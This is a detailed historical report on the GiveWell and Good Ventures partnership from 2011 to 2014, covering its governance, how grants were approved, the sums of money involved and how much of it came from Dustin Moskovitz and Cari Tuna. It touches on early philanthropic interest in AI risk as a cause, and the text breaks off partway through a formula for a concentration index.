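# Good Ventures, GiveWell and the concentration of philanthropic money, 2011–2014: how few people had to be persuaded about AI risk

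## Who were GiveWell and Good Ventures, and how did they come to work together?

Good Ventures is a foundation in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, created it in 2011 to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, is a charity evaluator whose staff study charities in depth and publish recommendations for donors. In June 2012 the two organisations announced that they would act as one team wherever their interests overlapped. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, their joint project began as GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

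The project later became an early and large funder of work on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it or misuse it. The Associated Press, in *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (2025), reported that the project had given more than $580 million to this field. Few people would have predicted this in 2011, when GiveWell was telling donors to buy mosquito nets and its co-founder was publicly arguing against the usual case for giving to prevent human extinction.

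### GiveWell and its demand for evidence

GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and researched in their spare time where to donate. *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, a Washington Post profile by Cha (2014), recounts that Karnofsky, then a hedge fund analyst, had tried to give away $5,000 one year but could not compare what different charities achieved. The friends asked private foundations to share what they had learned, and the foundations refused, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began doing the research full time. GiveWell's *Announcing the Clear Fund* describes their aim as giving donors of any size the kind of thorough analysis that only big grantmakers then had, in a form that outsiders could criticise.

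For the first few years GiveWell used a strict method, which Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, describes as passive and limited to proven programmes. "Passive" meant finding good existing charities and giving them money without conditions, and "proven" meant that a donor could be reasonably confident, on empirical evidence, that a gift would improve lives at a high rate per dollar. In the first round GiveWell invited applications from nonprofits of every kind and asked only for a convincing case, but very few charities had useful data of their own. The good evidence concerned types of programme, such as handing out insecticide-treated nets, which researchers had already studied in many places. GiveWell's staff therefore reviewed that research, listed priority programmes and looked for charities that delivered them. By the end of 2011 they had two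 top recommendations, the Against Malaria Foundation and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which fights a disease caused by parasitic worms.

A method like this is unlikely to favor a cause whose benefits are decades away and can't be measured in a trial. Some donors thought this was a plain error. They ranked charities by expected value, the size of a possible benefit multiplied by its probability, and argued that even a minute chance of saving the whole human race is worth more than any number of mosquito nets.

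Karnofsky replied in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He began with the example of a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars and another whose two hundred reviews average 4.75. The first has the higher average, but almost anyone would trust the second rating more. He argued that a rough estimate of a charity's value is like the three reviews. One should combine it with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before hearing the estimate, and let the prior dominate when the estimate is shaky. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the combined estimate is an average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance.

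The effect can be drastic. Suppose past experience suggests that a typical action has a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates the value of a particular action at 10. If the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1. In general, an estimate of X whose error is as large as X itself shrinks to X/(X² + 1), which for large X is just under 1/X. So past a certain point, a more extravagant claim should move a donor less. GiveWell had asked Dario Amodei, who a decade later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics.

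Karnofsky also objected on practical grounds that if donors reward the charity with the highest estimate, however flimsy, charities have no reason to disclose anything that might lower theirs.

The argument is about a type of estimate, and doesn't show that AI risk is small or that nobody can reduce it. It depends on errors being larger for estimates of larger benefits. A donor with better grounds for the estimate, or with a wider prior, could accept the argument and still fund work on AI risk, and GiveWell conceded that a prior is hard to justify formally. But in 2011 no charity working to prevent human extinction had evidence close to that behind mosquito nets, and GiveWell said it generally preferred strong evidence of a lot of good to weak evidence of far more. This effectively kept speculative causes off its list.

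### A fortune without a cause

Moskovitz was one of Mark Zuckerberg's roommates at Harvard. He moved west with Facebook, became its third employee and chief technology officer, and left in 2008 to start Asana, which makes software for coordinating work. In 2011, when he was 27, Forbes named him the world's youngest self-made billionaire. He had met Tuna two years earlier on a blind date that a colleague of hers arranged. She had just graduated from Yale and was a reporter in the Wall Street Journal's San Francisco bureau. By Cha's account, she realised only after a few dates how rich he was likely to become.

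In December 2010 Tuna and Moskovitz signed the Giving Pledge, a campaign that Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett had started earlier that year. Signers commit at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death (Loomis 2011, *Charity on a grand scale*). Tuna and Moskovitz were the youngest couple to join. In their pledge letter they named no cause, but promised to begin identifying, over the next few years, causes where their money could do the most good (Moskovitz 2010, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*). They decided how much to give away well before they knew what to fund, which is unusual for billionaires, and this left the choice open to whoever could make a good argument.

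Moskovitz was busy at Asana, so the search fell to Tuna. *Good Ventures*, a Stanford business school case (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015), dates her departure from the Journal to 2010, while Cha dates it to 2011. She recalled preparing for the change around the end of 2010, which fits either date. She treated the new job as a reporting assignment and interviewed hundreds of people in health, science, education and other fields.

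Most of them told her to follow her passions. Silicon Valley had models to offer. Zuckerberg had just given $100 million to the schools of Newark, and Sergey Brin of Google, who carries a gene that raises the risk of Parkinson's disease, had put large sums into research on it. Tuna thought this a respectable way to give but a poor fit for someone who wanted to do as much good as possible and had no favourite cause. (A cause, or cause area, in the sense this report needs, is a problem that a funder commits to as a field, with staff and a budget, as distinct from a single grant.)

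### From a book to a partnership

*The Life You Can Save*, a book by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, gave her search a direction. Singer argues that many people in rich countries could save lives at little cost to themselves, and that they ought to. According to *Cari Tuna*, a short biography on the EA Forum, she had previously thought of doing some good with her giving, and the book introduced her to the idea of doing as much as she could. Singer's ideas also helped give rise to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and then do it. In late 2013 the movement was still a niche, made up mainly of a few philosophers, techies and financiers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

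The book mentioned GiveWell, and at about the same time a mutual friend introduced Tuna to Karnofsky. One of their early conversations was about iodine. Iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability worldwide, and adding iodine to salt prevents it cheaply. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna call this conversation a turning point because it made them wonder how many other problems like this existed.

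Tuna joined GiveWell's board of directors in April 2011, a month before she and Moskovitz created Good Ventures. That December, in *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, she announced Good Ventures' first grants to GiveWell's top charities, $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. She also promised money over the coming months to six other groups that GiveWell had named as standouts, including GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

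These were small sums for a couple with billions, and Tuna said openly that the early grants were partly a way to learn. When a reader asked whether Good Ventures would fund anything GiveWell had not recommended, she said that it would, and that she wanted exposure to many fields and ways of working. She spent the year talking to major philanthropists, nonprofit staff and philanthropic advisers. Good Ventures also began to fund projects alongside large foundations so she could watch how their staff chose and vetted grants.

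At the end of that year she chose GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, the post that announced the partnership on 28 June 2012, reports that she did so because GiveWell was closest to Good Ventures in its values, it had given her the most useful help, and its research seemed to her at least as good as any she had seen from a foundation. She was more specific in her own posts. She had praised GiveWell's rigour and openness, and in reply to the same reader she named several other sources she admired, including a centre at the University of Pennsylvania and the poverty researchers at Yale and MIT. Unlike those sources, she wrote, GiveWell went on to make a judgement and name a few places to give, instead of leaving donors to choose for themselves.

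Tuna's comparison of GiveWell with the alternatives was not quite neutral. She was on GiveWell's board for most of the time she was making it, and the account of her reasons comes from GiveWell and Good Ventures themselves. Still, she spent a long time looking elsewhere. *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil 2015) describes her coming back to GiveWell repeatedly through 2011 and 2012.

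Karnofsky's stated reasons were about values too. Both organisations wanted to do as much good as possible for people anywhere in the world, both would consider any cause, and both wanted philanthropy to be more open to criticism. He thought that few others shared this outlook. GiveWell also had a problem that a large and flexible donor could help with, though the announcement does not mention it. Three weeks later Karnofsky explained that GiveWell had more or less run out of charities that met its original standard and did not expect to find more soon. Its staff had expected charities to bring their own plans, but charities kept asking what GiveWell would like to fund. If funders set the agenda, he reasoned, an organisation that waited for proven charities would be giving up a great deal. GiveWell had already started to look at riskier options. Research into these may end in a recommendation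 to start something new or to fund a field for years, which Good Ventures could act on but which is of little use to a small donor.

The partnership also made practical sense, because Good Ventures still had no paid staff in late 2013, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote about it, while GiveWell had ten full-time employees. GiveWell's staff had moved from New York and had been offered free office space at the foundation's headquarters. The two organizations remained separate, and each kept control of its own money.

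### The people already worried about AI

A global catastrophic risk is one bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. AI risk is another example. In 2011 few people studied it, and two small organisations did most of the institutional work on it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, was a nonprofit in the Bay Area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded it in 2000, at first to speed up the development of machines smarter than people. He soon came to think that such machines would by default pursue aims nobody had intended, with disastrous results, and the institute began working on how to prevent this. The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at the University of Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which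 closed in 2024. Its staff studied threats to human survival, prominently including AI. MIRI was outside academia and had a more radical reputation than Bostrom's group. Both had far less money than Good Ventures might one day spend.

It is hard to tell how receptive Tuna and Moskovitz already were to working on catastrophic risks. In a December 2014 interview, Cha writes that they thought of asteroids when they decided to give their fortune away, and quotes Tuna on wanting to consider anything that could "seriously derail humanity's progress." But by then such risks were an established part of the project. In December 2011, Tuna had written about reducing poverty and improving life for disadvantaged people, without mentioning catastrophe. The couple were probably open to the idea but had not yet committed to it.

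In mid-2012, the couple had a very large fortune with no fixed purpose, and a small research team was advising them on how to use it. The head of that team had published an argument against the standard reason for spending it on extinction risks. By December 2015, O'Neil could list AI among the causes the couple's money was supporting.

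## Who could decide what under the partnership?

Under the partnership that Karnofsky announced in June 2012, GiveWell and Good Ventures remained legally separate, and neither had authority over the other's money. Tuna was president of Good Ventures, and Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were co-executive directors of GiveWell. If one wanted to work on something that did not interest the other, it would do so alone, with its own resources.

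Where their interests overlapped, Good Ventures and GiveWell kept one list of priorities and divided the work by consensus so that nobody did it twice. If they could not agree, each would use its own resources as it liked, though Karnofsky wrote that this had not happened so far. Requests for money went to whichever organisation was managing the area, so if someone brought Tuna an idea in one of GiveWell's areas, she would pass it on instead of evaluating it herself. When an outsider gave one organisation material in confidence, it would try to get permission to share it with the other. They were also experimenting with screening and training new hires together, since both wanted similar people, and an applicant to one might interview with both at once.

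Karnofsky admitted that the arrangement was unusual, and that this might be because it was a bad idea. That was why the two sides had been clear about how to handle disagreements. But he preferred the explanation that companies have profits to divide. Since two nonprofits with the same aims do not, he thought they could work as a team without putting anyone in charge.

This is plausible as long as everyone agrees. But a rule that each side decides about its own resources gives more power to a foundation with billions of dollars behind it than to a small research group. If they had fallen out over a grant, GiveWell would still have had its analysts but would have lost access to Good Ventures' fortune.

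### One grant, from idea to payment

Suppose that in the summer of 2013 a university researcher asks Tuna for $200,000 to study how countries could feed themselves after an enormous volcanic eruption. The steps in this imaginary case follow what the two organisations have published about how they worked.

Tuna first has to decide whether both organisations care about the subject. If they don't, the common process does not apply, and she can fund the study or turn it down without asking anyone at GiveWell. If they do, and GiveWell is managing that area, she forwards the request.

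At GiveWell the study competes with everything else on the priority list. Karnofsky, Hassenfeld or the staff member looking into the area can drop it without a veto by deciding that other things deserve the time, and probably most ideas ended this way. If they like the idea, someone talks to the researcher and to other people in the field, works out what the money would pay for and makes the case. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld can still stop it then, because they run the organisation that would make the recommendation.

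The recommendation then goes to Tuna. Alexander Berger, who helped start GiveWell Labs and later became chief executive of the organisation that grew out of it, recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) that approval in the very early days was "an email to Cari". Good Ventures pays if she agrees, and the published rules provide no way to appeal a refusal. GiveWell could still offer the study to other donors, but its usual audience was people who gave $250,000 a year or less.

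A refusal by Tuna was more final than one by GiveWell. She had agreed to leave the evaluation to GiveWell in the areas it managed, but Good Ventures kept full authority over its money. It could in principle have paid for a study that GiveWell had rejected, while GiveWell could not make it pay for anything.

The published rules did not give GiveWell's board a vote on individual grants or require separate approval from Moskovitz, although it was his fortune and he could presumably have objected. By 2015 Tuna was sending grants above a certain size to a grants team or to Good Ventures' board for approval. It is unclear what that size was, or whether she already did this in 2013.

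The last step changed in mid-2015. According to Open Philanthropy, most of its grants from then on came from a donor-advised fund, an account that donors pay into at another organisation. The project's staff recommended each grant, but the organisation that housed the fund had the final legal authority to accept or reject it.

### Putting the rules on paper

In 2012 GiveWell's board met to discuss how GiveWell was changing, including the worry that a research group known for its independence had tied itself to one very rich couple. GiveWell published the audio and a summary of the meeting. It would go on working closely with Good Ventures but did not plan to become a consultant to it or to any other major donor. It wanted to keep choosing its own priorities, publishing its analysis in full and finding enough good charities for its other donors. It also did not want outsiders to think that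 Good Ventures had undue influence over its research. The staff planned to write guidelines on major donors that would protect GiveWell's independence and disclose any such donor's part in the research.

In the same post, GiveWell stopped separating its traditional research from GiveWell Labs and put most of its research capacity into work that was in some sense experimental. It gave the shortage of new proven charities as the reason, and that may well have been the whole reason. But having a large donor who was willing to pay for experiments must have made the change easier, and a promise not to tailor research to a donor doesn't rule out that kind of influence.

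GiveWell also wrote a policy on working with Good Ventures. GiveWell (2012) links to it from the page for a board meeting on 2 July 2012, so a version may have existed within days of the partnership's announcement. According to the May 2016 version, the two organisations shared an office that Good Ventures leased, and Good Ventures donated GiveWell's share. Staff of one could represent the other in a meeting only with explicit permission for that meeting or purpose. They could interview each other's job candidates, and if both organisations wanted to hire the same person, both could make an offer and let the candidate choose. They could also share information that someone had informally called confidential, provided the other organisation kept it confidential. An earlier, undated version limited this sharing to a need-to-know basis, wording that no longer appeared in 2016.

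Nearly all of this policy is about how Good Ventures and GiveWell would cooperate. The list ends with a short statement that the two were independent, with separate money, staff and governing bodies, and that each decided how to use its own resources.

They also signed a memorandum of understanding about their roles in the project. GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), a short paper for the board meeting of 17 June 2015, does not date the signing, but GiveWell had only recently sent the memorandum to a lawyer, who suggested minor changes. So for at least part of the project, and quite possibly for most of 2012–2014, the two organisations had no signed memorandum and relied on public statements, habit and trust.

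According to the paper, GiveWell's staff researched giving opportunities, and Good Ventures reviewed the research and decided whether to fund them. Karnofsky was responsible for day-to-day operations. Tuna approved grants, or sent the largest ones on for approval. Karnofsky and Tuna both belonged to a leadership team with Hassenfeld, Berger and Howie Lempel, an early employee. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld both had to approve any new hire. Each organisation's board kept its existing responsibilities.

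Ownership was more mixed. Good Ventures owned the project's web address and had applied for the trademark, while the two organizations jointly owned the copyright in what the staff wrote. GiveWell employed everyone who worked on the project and paid its expenses, and Good Ventures covered half the cost through grants to GiveWell. According to the paper, if Good Ventures wanted better furniture than GiveWell would have bought for itself, Good Ventures paid for it, and the cost did not count as support for GiveWell.

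The directors did not have to vote on any of this. In the agenda, GiveWell (2015) described the item as an open discussion of a topic raised at earlier meetings. *Minutes for the June 17, 2015 meeting of the Clear Fund* (GiveWell, 2015; the Clear Fund is GiveWell's legal name) show that the discussion took about 45 minutes of the 71-minute meeting, so the directors evidently did not think it a formality. But the partnership they were discussing was already three years old.

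### Tuna on both sides

Tuna was president of GiveWell's largest donor and also sat on the board that oversaw GiveWell. GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board of Directors Meeting Agenda for April 29, 2013* (2013) lists her among seven directors whom the staff proposed for re-election. Two years later the board had ten members. In a paper of routine items for the June 2015 meeting, GiveWell (2015) listed her as treasurer and Karnofsky as secretary. GiveWell also told the directors in that paper that it had no noteworthy partnerships or joint ventures, although they were about to spend most of the meeting on one. The bylaws required a statement on the subject to protect GiveWell's tax exemption, and GiveWell may have meant the terms in a narrower legal sense.

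One vote in seven or ten does not control a board, but other directors also had connections to the project. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld both sat on the board and ran the organisation it oversaw. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who joined in December 2013, was a friend of Berger and had taught him at college. Reich also co-directed a Stanford centre on philanthropy, and Tuna had once served on its advisory board. GiveWell made these ties public in *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), a page it still updates.

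The board discussed GiveWell's relationship with Good Ventures at least twice without Good Ventures in the room. GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2013), the page for the 6 May meeting, says that the longest cut in the published audio removed a closed-door conversation about the relationship. GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2014) gives the same explanation for one of the cuts in the audio of the 18 August meeting. Tuna presumably left for these conversations or did not attend the meetings.

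GiveWell's board adopted a written *Conflict of Interest Policy for Board Members, Officers, and Key Persons* on 21 February 2017. A director with an interest in a transaction must disclose that interest in writing, must not use personal influence to promote the transaction, and must leave the room during the discussion, though they may answer questions first. The director can count towards the quorum, but their vote does not count. The other directors must consider alternatives and find the transaction fair to GiveWell. An earlier written rule may have existed, but the closed-door conversations are the only solid evidence of recusal in 2012–2014.

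As another protection, GiveWell announced in October 2013 that it would ask Good Ventures to pay no more than 20% of its operating costs. Hassenfeld (2015), in *Change in our Fundraising Policy for the Open Philanthropy Project*, reported that the board had since changed the limit to cover only GiveWell's work on top charities, and that Good Ventures was paying half the cost of the Open Philanthropy Project. This arrangement makes sense if the project was a service to Good Ventures, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that the project was simply part of an independent GiveWell.

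### The people who did the work

GiveWell's staff was small, with 11 full-time employees at the beginning of 2014 and 18 in early 2015. It also had a group of writers, which had grown from one to eight, to turn conversations with experts into notes. Only five of the 18 employees worked mainly on the Open Philanthropy Project. The other 13 did a mix of research on top charities and work that served both projects, such as administration and content checking. Each project accounted for roughly half of payroll costs, partly because senior staff were spending more of their time on the newer one.

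At the start of 2014, GiveWell counted only Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Berger as senior staff. Other employees took on more that year, leading all four of the new charity reviews and all three site visits, which freed the senior staff for the Open Philanthropy Project and management. Good Ventures had almost no staff. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation did some of its administration, and although Tuna had a grants team by mid-2015, GiveWell did the research.

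In 2012–2014 the project had so few staff that if one or two of them took a cause seriously, it already had the attention of a large share of the people available. The project later grew, and by June 2016 GiveWell had 38 full-time staff, according to a listener's notes on the audio of *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting*.

### Whose sign-off?

The clearest rule about approvals dates from 2016. Helen Toner, who managed the logistics of grantmaking, described the process in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a post on the project's website. As first published by Open Philanthropy, the post required formal approval from both Tuna and Karnofsky before a recommendation could go ahead. The current version no longer names them and requires approval from senior programme staff or members of the leadership team.

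Toner describes two points at which an idea needed approval. The investigator, usually a programme officer who specialised in the field, began with basic questions about the grant's purpose, cost, timing and risks. The investigator then needed permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant, so that applicants would not spend weeks preparing a case for a grant nobody wanted to make. After that, the investigator and applicant worked out the details, and Tuna and Karnofsky made the final decision. Another member of staff sometimes questioned the case intensively but could not formally block it.

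Tuna and Karnofsky worked closely with the investigators every day and looked at a grant more than once as it developed, whereas at some other foundations, Toner noted, a board or benefactor reviews proposals at periodic meetings. Toner thought having only Tuna and Karnofsky as decision-makers made more sophisticated grants possible. How closely they examined a grant depended on its size, the field and how much they trusted the investigator. The plan was for them eventually to do little more than spot-check a claim or two.

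An update of March 2017 quantified that trust as the 50/40/10 rule. For at least 50% of a programme officer's grantmaking, Karnofsky and Tuna had to understand the case and agree with it. For at least 90%, they had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to 10% could fail both tests, subject to some basic checks and a much shorter approval process. An officer with $10 million to give therefore had to convince them about at least $5 million of it, and could give another $4 million to projects they could only imagine agreeing with and $1 million to projects that failed both tests.

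By 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna had deliberately reduced their control over individual grants. Most grants still needed their approval, and they had chosen the officers and the fields.

The two-person rule cannot be assumed to have applied in 2012. There is good evidence that Tuna had to approve grants from Good Ventures in the early years. The 2012 announcement gave Good Ventures full authority over its own money, Berger remembers the emails, and in June 2015 GiveWell told its board that Tuna decided. It is less certain that Karnofsky's approval was formally required before 2016. He led the project, and it is hard to imagine a recommendation reaching Tuna against his wishes. But Hassenfeld held the same rank, and Berger, writing a decade later, mentions only the email. The safest description is that one person could release the money and that two or three others largely controlled which proposals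 reached her with GiveWell's support.

### A brand, then a company

The first renaming changed none of this. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, announced in August that GiveWell Labs had a new name and website. He wanted a name that did not belong to only one of the two partners running the project. He also wanted some distance from GiveWell's brand, because the work was becoming very different from finding proven charities for the global poor. But the Open Philanthropy Project was only a brand, and its staff still formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures.

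The Open Philanthropy Project became an independent organisation on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that most staff by then worked on only one of the two projects, and that each project's reputation could get in the way of the other. Some people who dealt with the Open Philanthropy Project expected it to want the same kind of evidence as GiveWell, and its more debatable grants might damage GiveWell's reputation for caution. He wrote that the two groups would not have decided to merge if they had first met in 2017.

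This time a committee of four directors, Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer, handled the sale. The interested parties, Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, took no part in its discussions or votes. According to GiveWell, the board hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm and sold the project's assets for $2.65 million. Fifteen employees moved to the new organisation, including Karnofsky, who gave up his post as co-executive director of GiveWell. He and Tuna stayed on GiveWell's board. Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's sole executive director, continued to spend 10–20% of his time on the Open Philanthropy Project.

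The new organisation was a limited liability company (LLC), though it did not expect to make a profit. Its staff could recommend investments, and gifts to some advocacy groups, that a private foundation would have had trouble supporting. The project had already recommended a stake in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat. The LLC did not have to file the tax forms that nonprofits file, but the money that paid for its running costs was no longer tax-deductible. It employed staff and recommended grants, while other bodies, such as Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, still made the grants.

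The board changed more than the job did. Until 2017 the staff had answered to GiveWell's board, where Tuna was one of many directors, several of whom had no part in the project. The LLC's five managers were the two donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, and three people who had built the project, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Berger. GiveWell's independent directors had never voted on grants, but they had approved the budget and the executives' pay, and they could meet without the donor present. The new board had no independent members in that role.

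Tuna and Moskovitz kept authority over their own money. Berger wrote in 2024 that the organisation had always recommended grants and had never ultimately controlled the couple's money. Both, and Tuna especially, were very involved at the start, less so later, and then more again. By 2024 they were weighing in on some decisions that staff had recently been making alone. They also had a say in the largest choices, such as how to divide their money between global catastrophic risks and global health and wellbeing. Staff began preparing a recommendation to them on this at the end of 2022.

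Karnofsky left in April 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* (2025) lists Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger as the LLC's four managers. A related nonprofit, which employs most of the researchers, has a separate board. Tuna chairs that board too, and she and Moskovitz again hold two of the four seats. Tuna also still sits on GiveWell's board, according to a GiveWell page last updated in December 2025 (GiveWell 2017).

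The organisation took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) concedes that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". That is close to the role GiveWell's board had ruled out for GiveWell in 2012, and giving up the project was perhaps the surest way for GiveWell to keep that promise.

With the renaming, each of the organisation's programmes became a fund that other donors could join, and donors who preferred to choose individual grants could ask for a list suited to their priorities. Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in the first part of 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). These donors decide where their own money goes, as Tuna and Moskovitz do with theirs. Good Ventures remained the main funder in 2025 and had no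 employees of its own.

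## How much money was involved, and how much of it came from one couple?

In October 2014 Moskovitz was worth about $8 billion, which is roughly the most the couple could ever give. Good Ventures' main grantmaking body paid out about $34 million to charities that year. Good Ventures made about $8 million of grants on the advice of the Open Philanthropy Project. That $8 million, about a thousandth of the fortune, is the best measure of how much GiveWell's staff could steer towards causes of their own choosing.

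### A fortune made of Facebook shares

Forbes put Moskovitz's wealth at $1.4 billion in October 2010, all of it apparently from a 6% stake in Facebook, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Zuckerberg Not the Youngest Billionaire* (2010). Time reported that the estimate had risen to $2.7 billion by March 2011. The Fiscal Times' *Facebook's IPO* (2012) forecast that Facebook's stock market listing in May 2012 would leave him with more than $5 billion. The $8 billion is also a Forbes estimate, reported in Business Insider India's *Dustin Moskovitz, The Second Youngest Billionaire In America* (2014). Two years later Forbes had raised it to $9.6 billion, according to Covello's *What America’s Second Richest Entrepreneur Under 40 Wants You to Know* (2016).

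Estimates like these mostly follow a share price, so they are rough and can change quickly. If nearly all the money was still in Facebook shares in 2014, a 5% rise in the price would have added about $400 million, more than ten times what Good Ventures granted that year. Between March 2011 and October 2014 Moskovitz's estimated wealth rose by $5.3 billion. The couple had promised to give most of their money away, but Good Ventures' main body spent only about $50 million from 2011 to 2014, or about 1% of that increase.

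### Money set aside and money paid out

Tuna and Moskovitz gave through two legal entities with almost the same name. The older, Good Ventures, was a supporting organisation, which is a charity that exists to support another, in this case the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Good Ventures Foundation was a private foundation whose first tax filing covers the year to June 2013.

From 2012 to 2014 the supporting organisation took in about $230 million and spent about $50 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures*. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that the private foundation had taken in another $253 million by June 2014 and had paid out only $2.4 million. Together they had received more than $480 million and spent or paid out about $53 million. Donors who move shares into a foundation can't legally take them back, but charities receive nothing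 until the foundation makes a grant. Judging the couple by their contributions would therefore have overstated their giving about ninefold.

Even the $480 million was only about 6% of the couple's fortune. In late 2015 they still personally owned most of what they intended to give, and they could have changed their minds.

Siviq, a website that republishes tax returns, lists all 36 grants the supporting organisation made in 2014. They totalled $34.3 million, and the six largest made up three-quarters of that. GiveDirectly received two grants of $5 million each, the Against Malaria Foundation received $5 million, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative received $3 million. The Pew Charitable Trusts received $3 million for a project on public safety. The last of the six was $5 million for education reform in Newark, which Zuckerberg had also supported.

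The couple appears to have made the Newark grant without GiveWell, as the partnership allowed. Many of the smaller grants were for policy research, including several studies of marijuana laws and about $1.5 million for a pilot project to help Haitians get legal seasonal work in the United States. None of the 36 grants was for work on AI.

### What the staff could steer

GiveWell measures its influence by money moved, the donations to its recommended charities that it can trace to its advice. It published totals of $5.3 million for 2011 (GiveWell's annual review) and $9.57 million for 2012 (GiveWell (2013)). These aren't quite comparable with the later totals, because the first includes about $1 million that donors had committed to GiveWell Labs and the second includes $1.1 million in "learning grants" that Good Ventures made to groups outside the list of top charities. From 2013 GiveWell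 counted grants of this kind separately, so the table excludes them from money moved for 2011 and 2012.

| Year | Moskovitz's estimated wealth | Spending by Good Ventures (supporting organisation) | GiveWell's money moved | Part from Good Ventures | Other Good Ventures grants on GiveWell's advice | GiveWell's expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $2.7 billion (March) | $0.2 million | $4.3 million | $0.75 million (17%) | – | – |
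| 2012 | over $5 billion (May forecast) | $5.7 million | $8.5 million | $2.0 million (24%) | $1.1 million | $0.56 million |
| 2013 | – | $8.8 million | $17.4 million | $9.3 million (53%) | $0.9 million | $0.96 million |
| 2014 | $8 billion (October) | $35.6 million | $27.8 million | $14.8 million (53%) | $8.1 million | $1.8 million |

The spending column includes fees and other costs as well as grants, and it doesn't exactly match GiveWell's figures. Since 2012 GiveWell's reporting year has run from February to January, because so many people donate around the new year. Good Ventures also put up $5 million to match other people's gifts to GiveDirectly. GiveWell included this money in its 2013 total, but it seems to appear in Good Ventures' tax return for 2014. This would explain how Good Ventures could give $9.3 million to GiveWell's charities in a year when it spent only $8.8 million.

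Good Ventures announced $750,000 in grants in December 2011, but the supporting organisation spent only $171,425 in that whole year. It may have paid the grants in 2012, or the couple may have paid them from another account.

GiveWell's research guided both kinds of grant, but the staff had much more freedom with the second kind. Money for top charities had to go to groups that met GiveWell's standard of evidence, and no group working on AI risk could have met it. The other grants had no such limit, although Tuna still had to approve them. They were very small at first. In 2013 there were five, worth $895,000 in total, according to GiveWell's metrics report for that year. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, received two, worth $350,000. The rest paid for research on drug policy, a project at Pepperdine University and a new charity called New Incentives.

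The total was nine times larger in 2014. It was still only about a tenth of one per cent of Moskovitz's estimated wealth.

The staff also had some influence over other people's money. GiveWell reported that they introduced the Laura and John Arnold Foundation to the Meta-Research Innovation Center at Stanford, which studies how to make research more reliable, and that the foundation then committed up to $6 million to the center.

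### Half the money from one donor

Good Ventures gave 53% of the money GiveWell moved in both 2013 and 2014. Including the grants it made through the Open Philanthropy Project raises its 2014 share to 64%. In 2015 it gave $70.4 million of the $103.7 million GiveWell moved, or 68%.

In 2013, most of GiveWell's other donors gave less than $1,000 each. Good Ventures gave about eight times as much as all 7,136 of them together. Only six other donors gave $100,000 or more, and their gifts totaled $1.35 million, about a seventh of what Good Ventures gave.

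These shares are probably a little too high. GiveWell knew exactly what Good Ventures had given, but it could miss donors who read its website and gave directly to a charity. In 2013 three of its recommended charities received $2.4 million from donors whose reasons nobody had recorded. If GiveWell's advice had prompted all those gifts, Good Ventures' share for the year would have been 47%.

Good Ventures' share rose because its giving grew faster than other donors'. Excluding Good Ventures and the early commitments to GiveWell Labs, money moved still grew from about $3.5 million in 2011 to $13 million in 2014.

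GiveWell also depended on a few people for its own budget. Its expenses more than tripled between 2012 and 2014, and in 2014 four institutions and nine individuals supplied about 75% of its funding. While the Open Philanthropy Project was still part of GiveWell, Good Ventures granted $1,994,850 for the running costs of both, more than the $1.8 million GiveWell spent in all of 2014. GiveWell advised on $22.9 million of Good Ventures' giving that year, so the advice cost about 8 cents per dollar granted, even if all of GiveWell's spending is counted toward that work.

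### A measure of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of everyone in a market. If n funders have shares s₁, s₂ and so on, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

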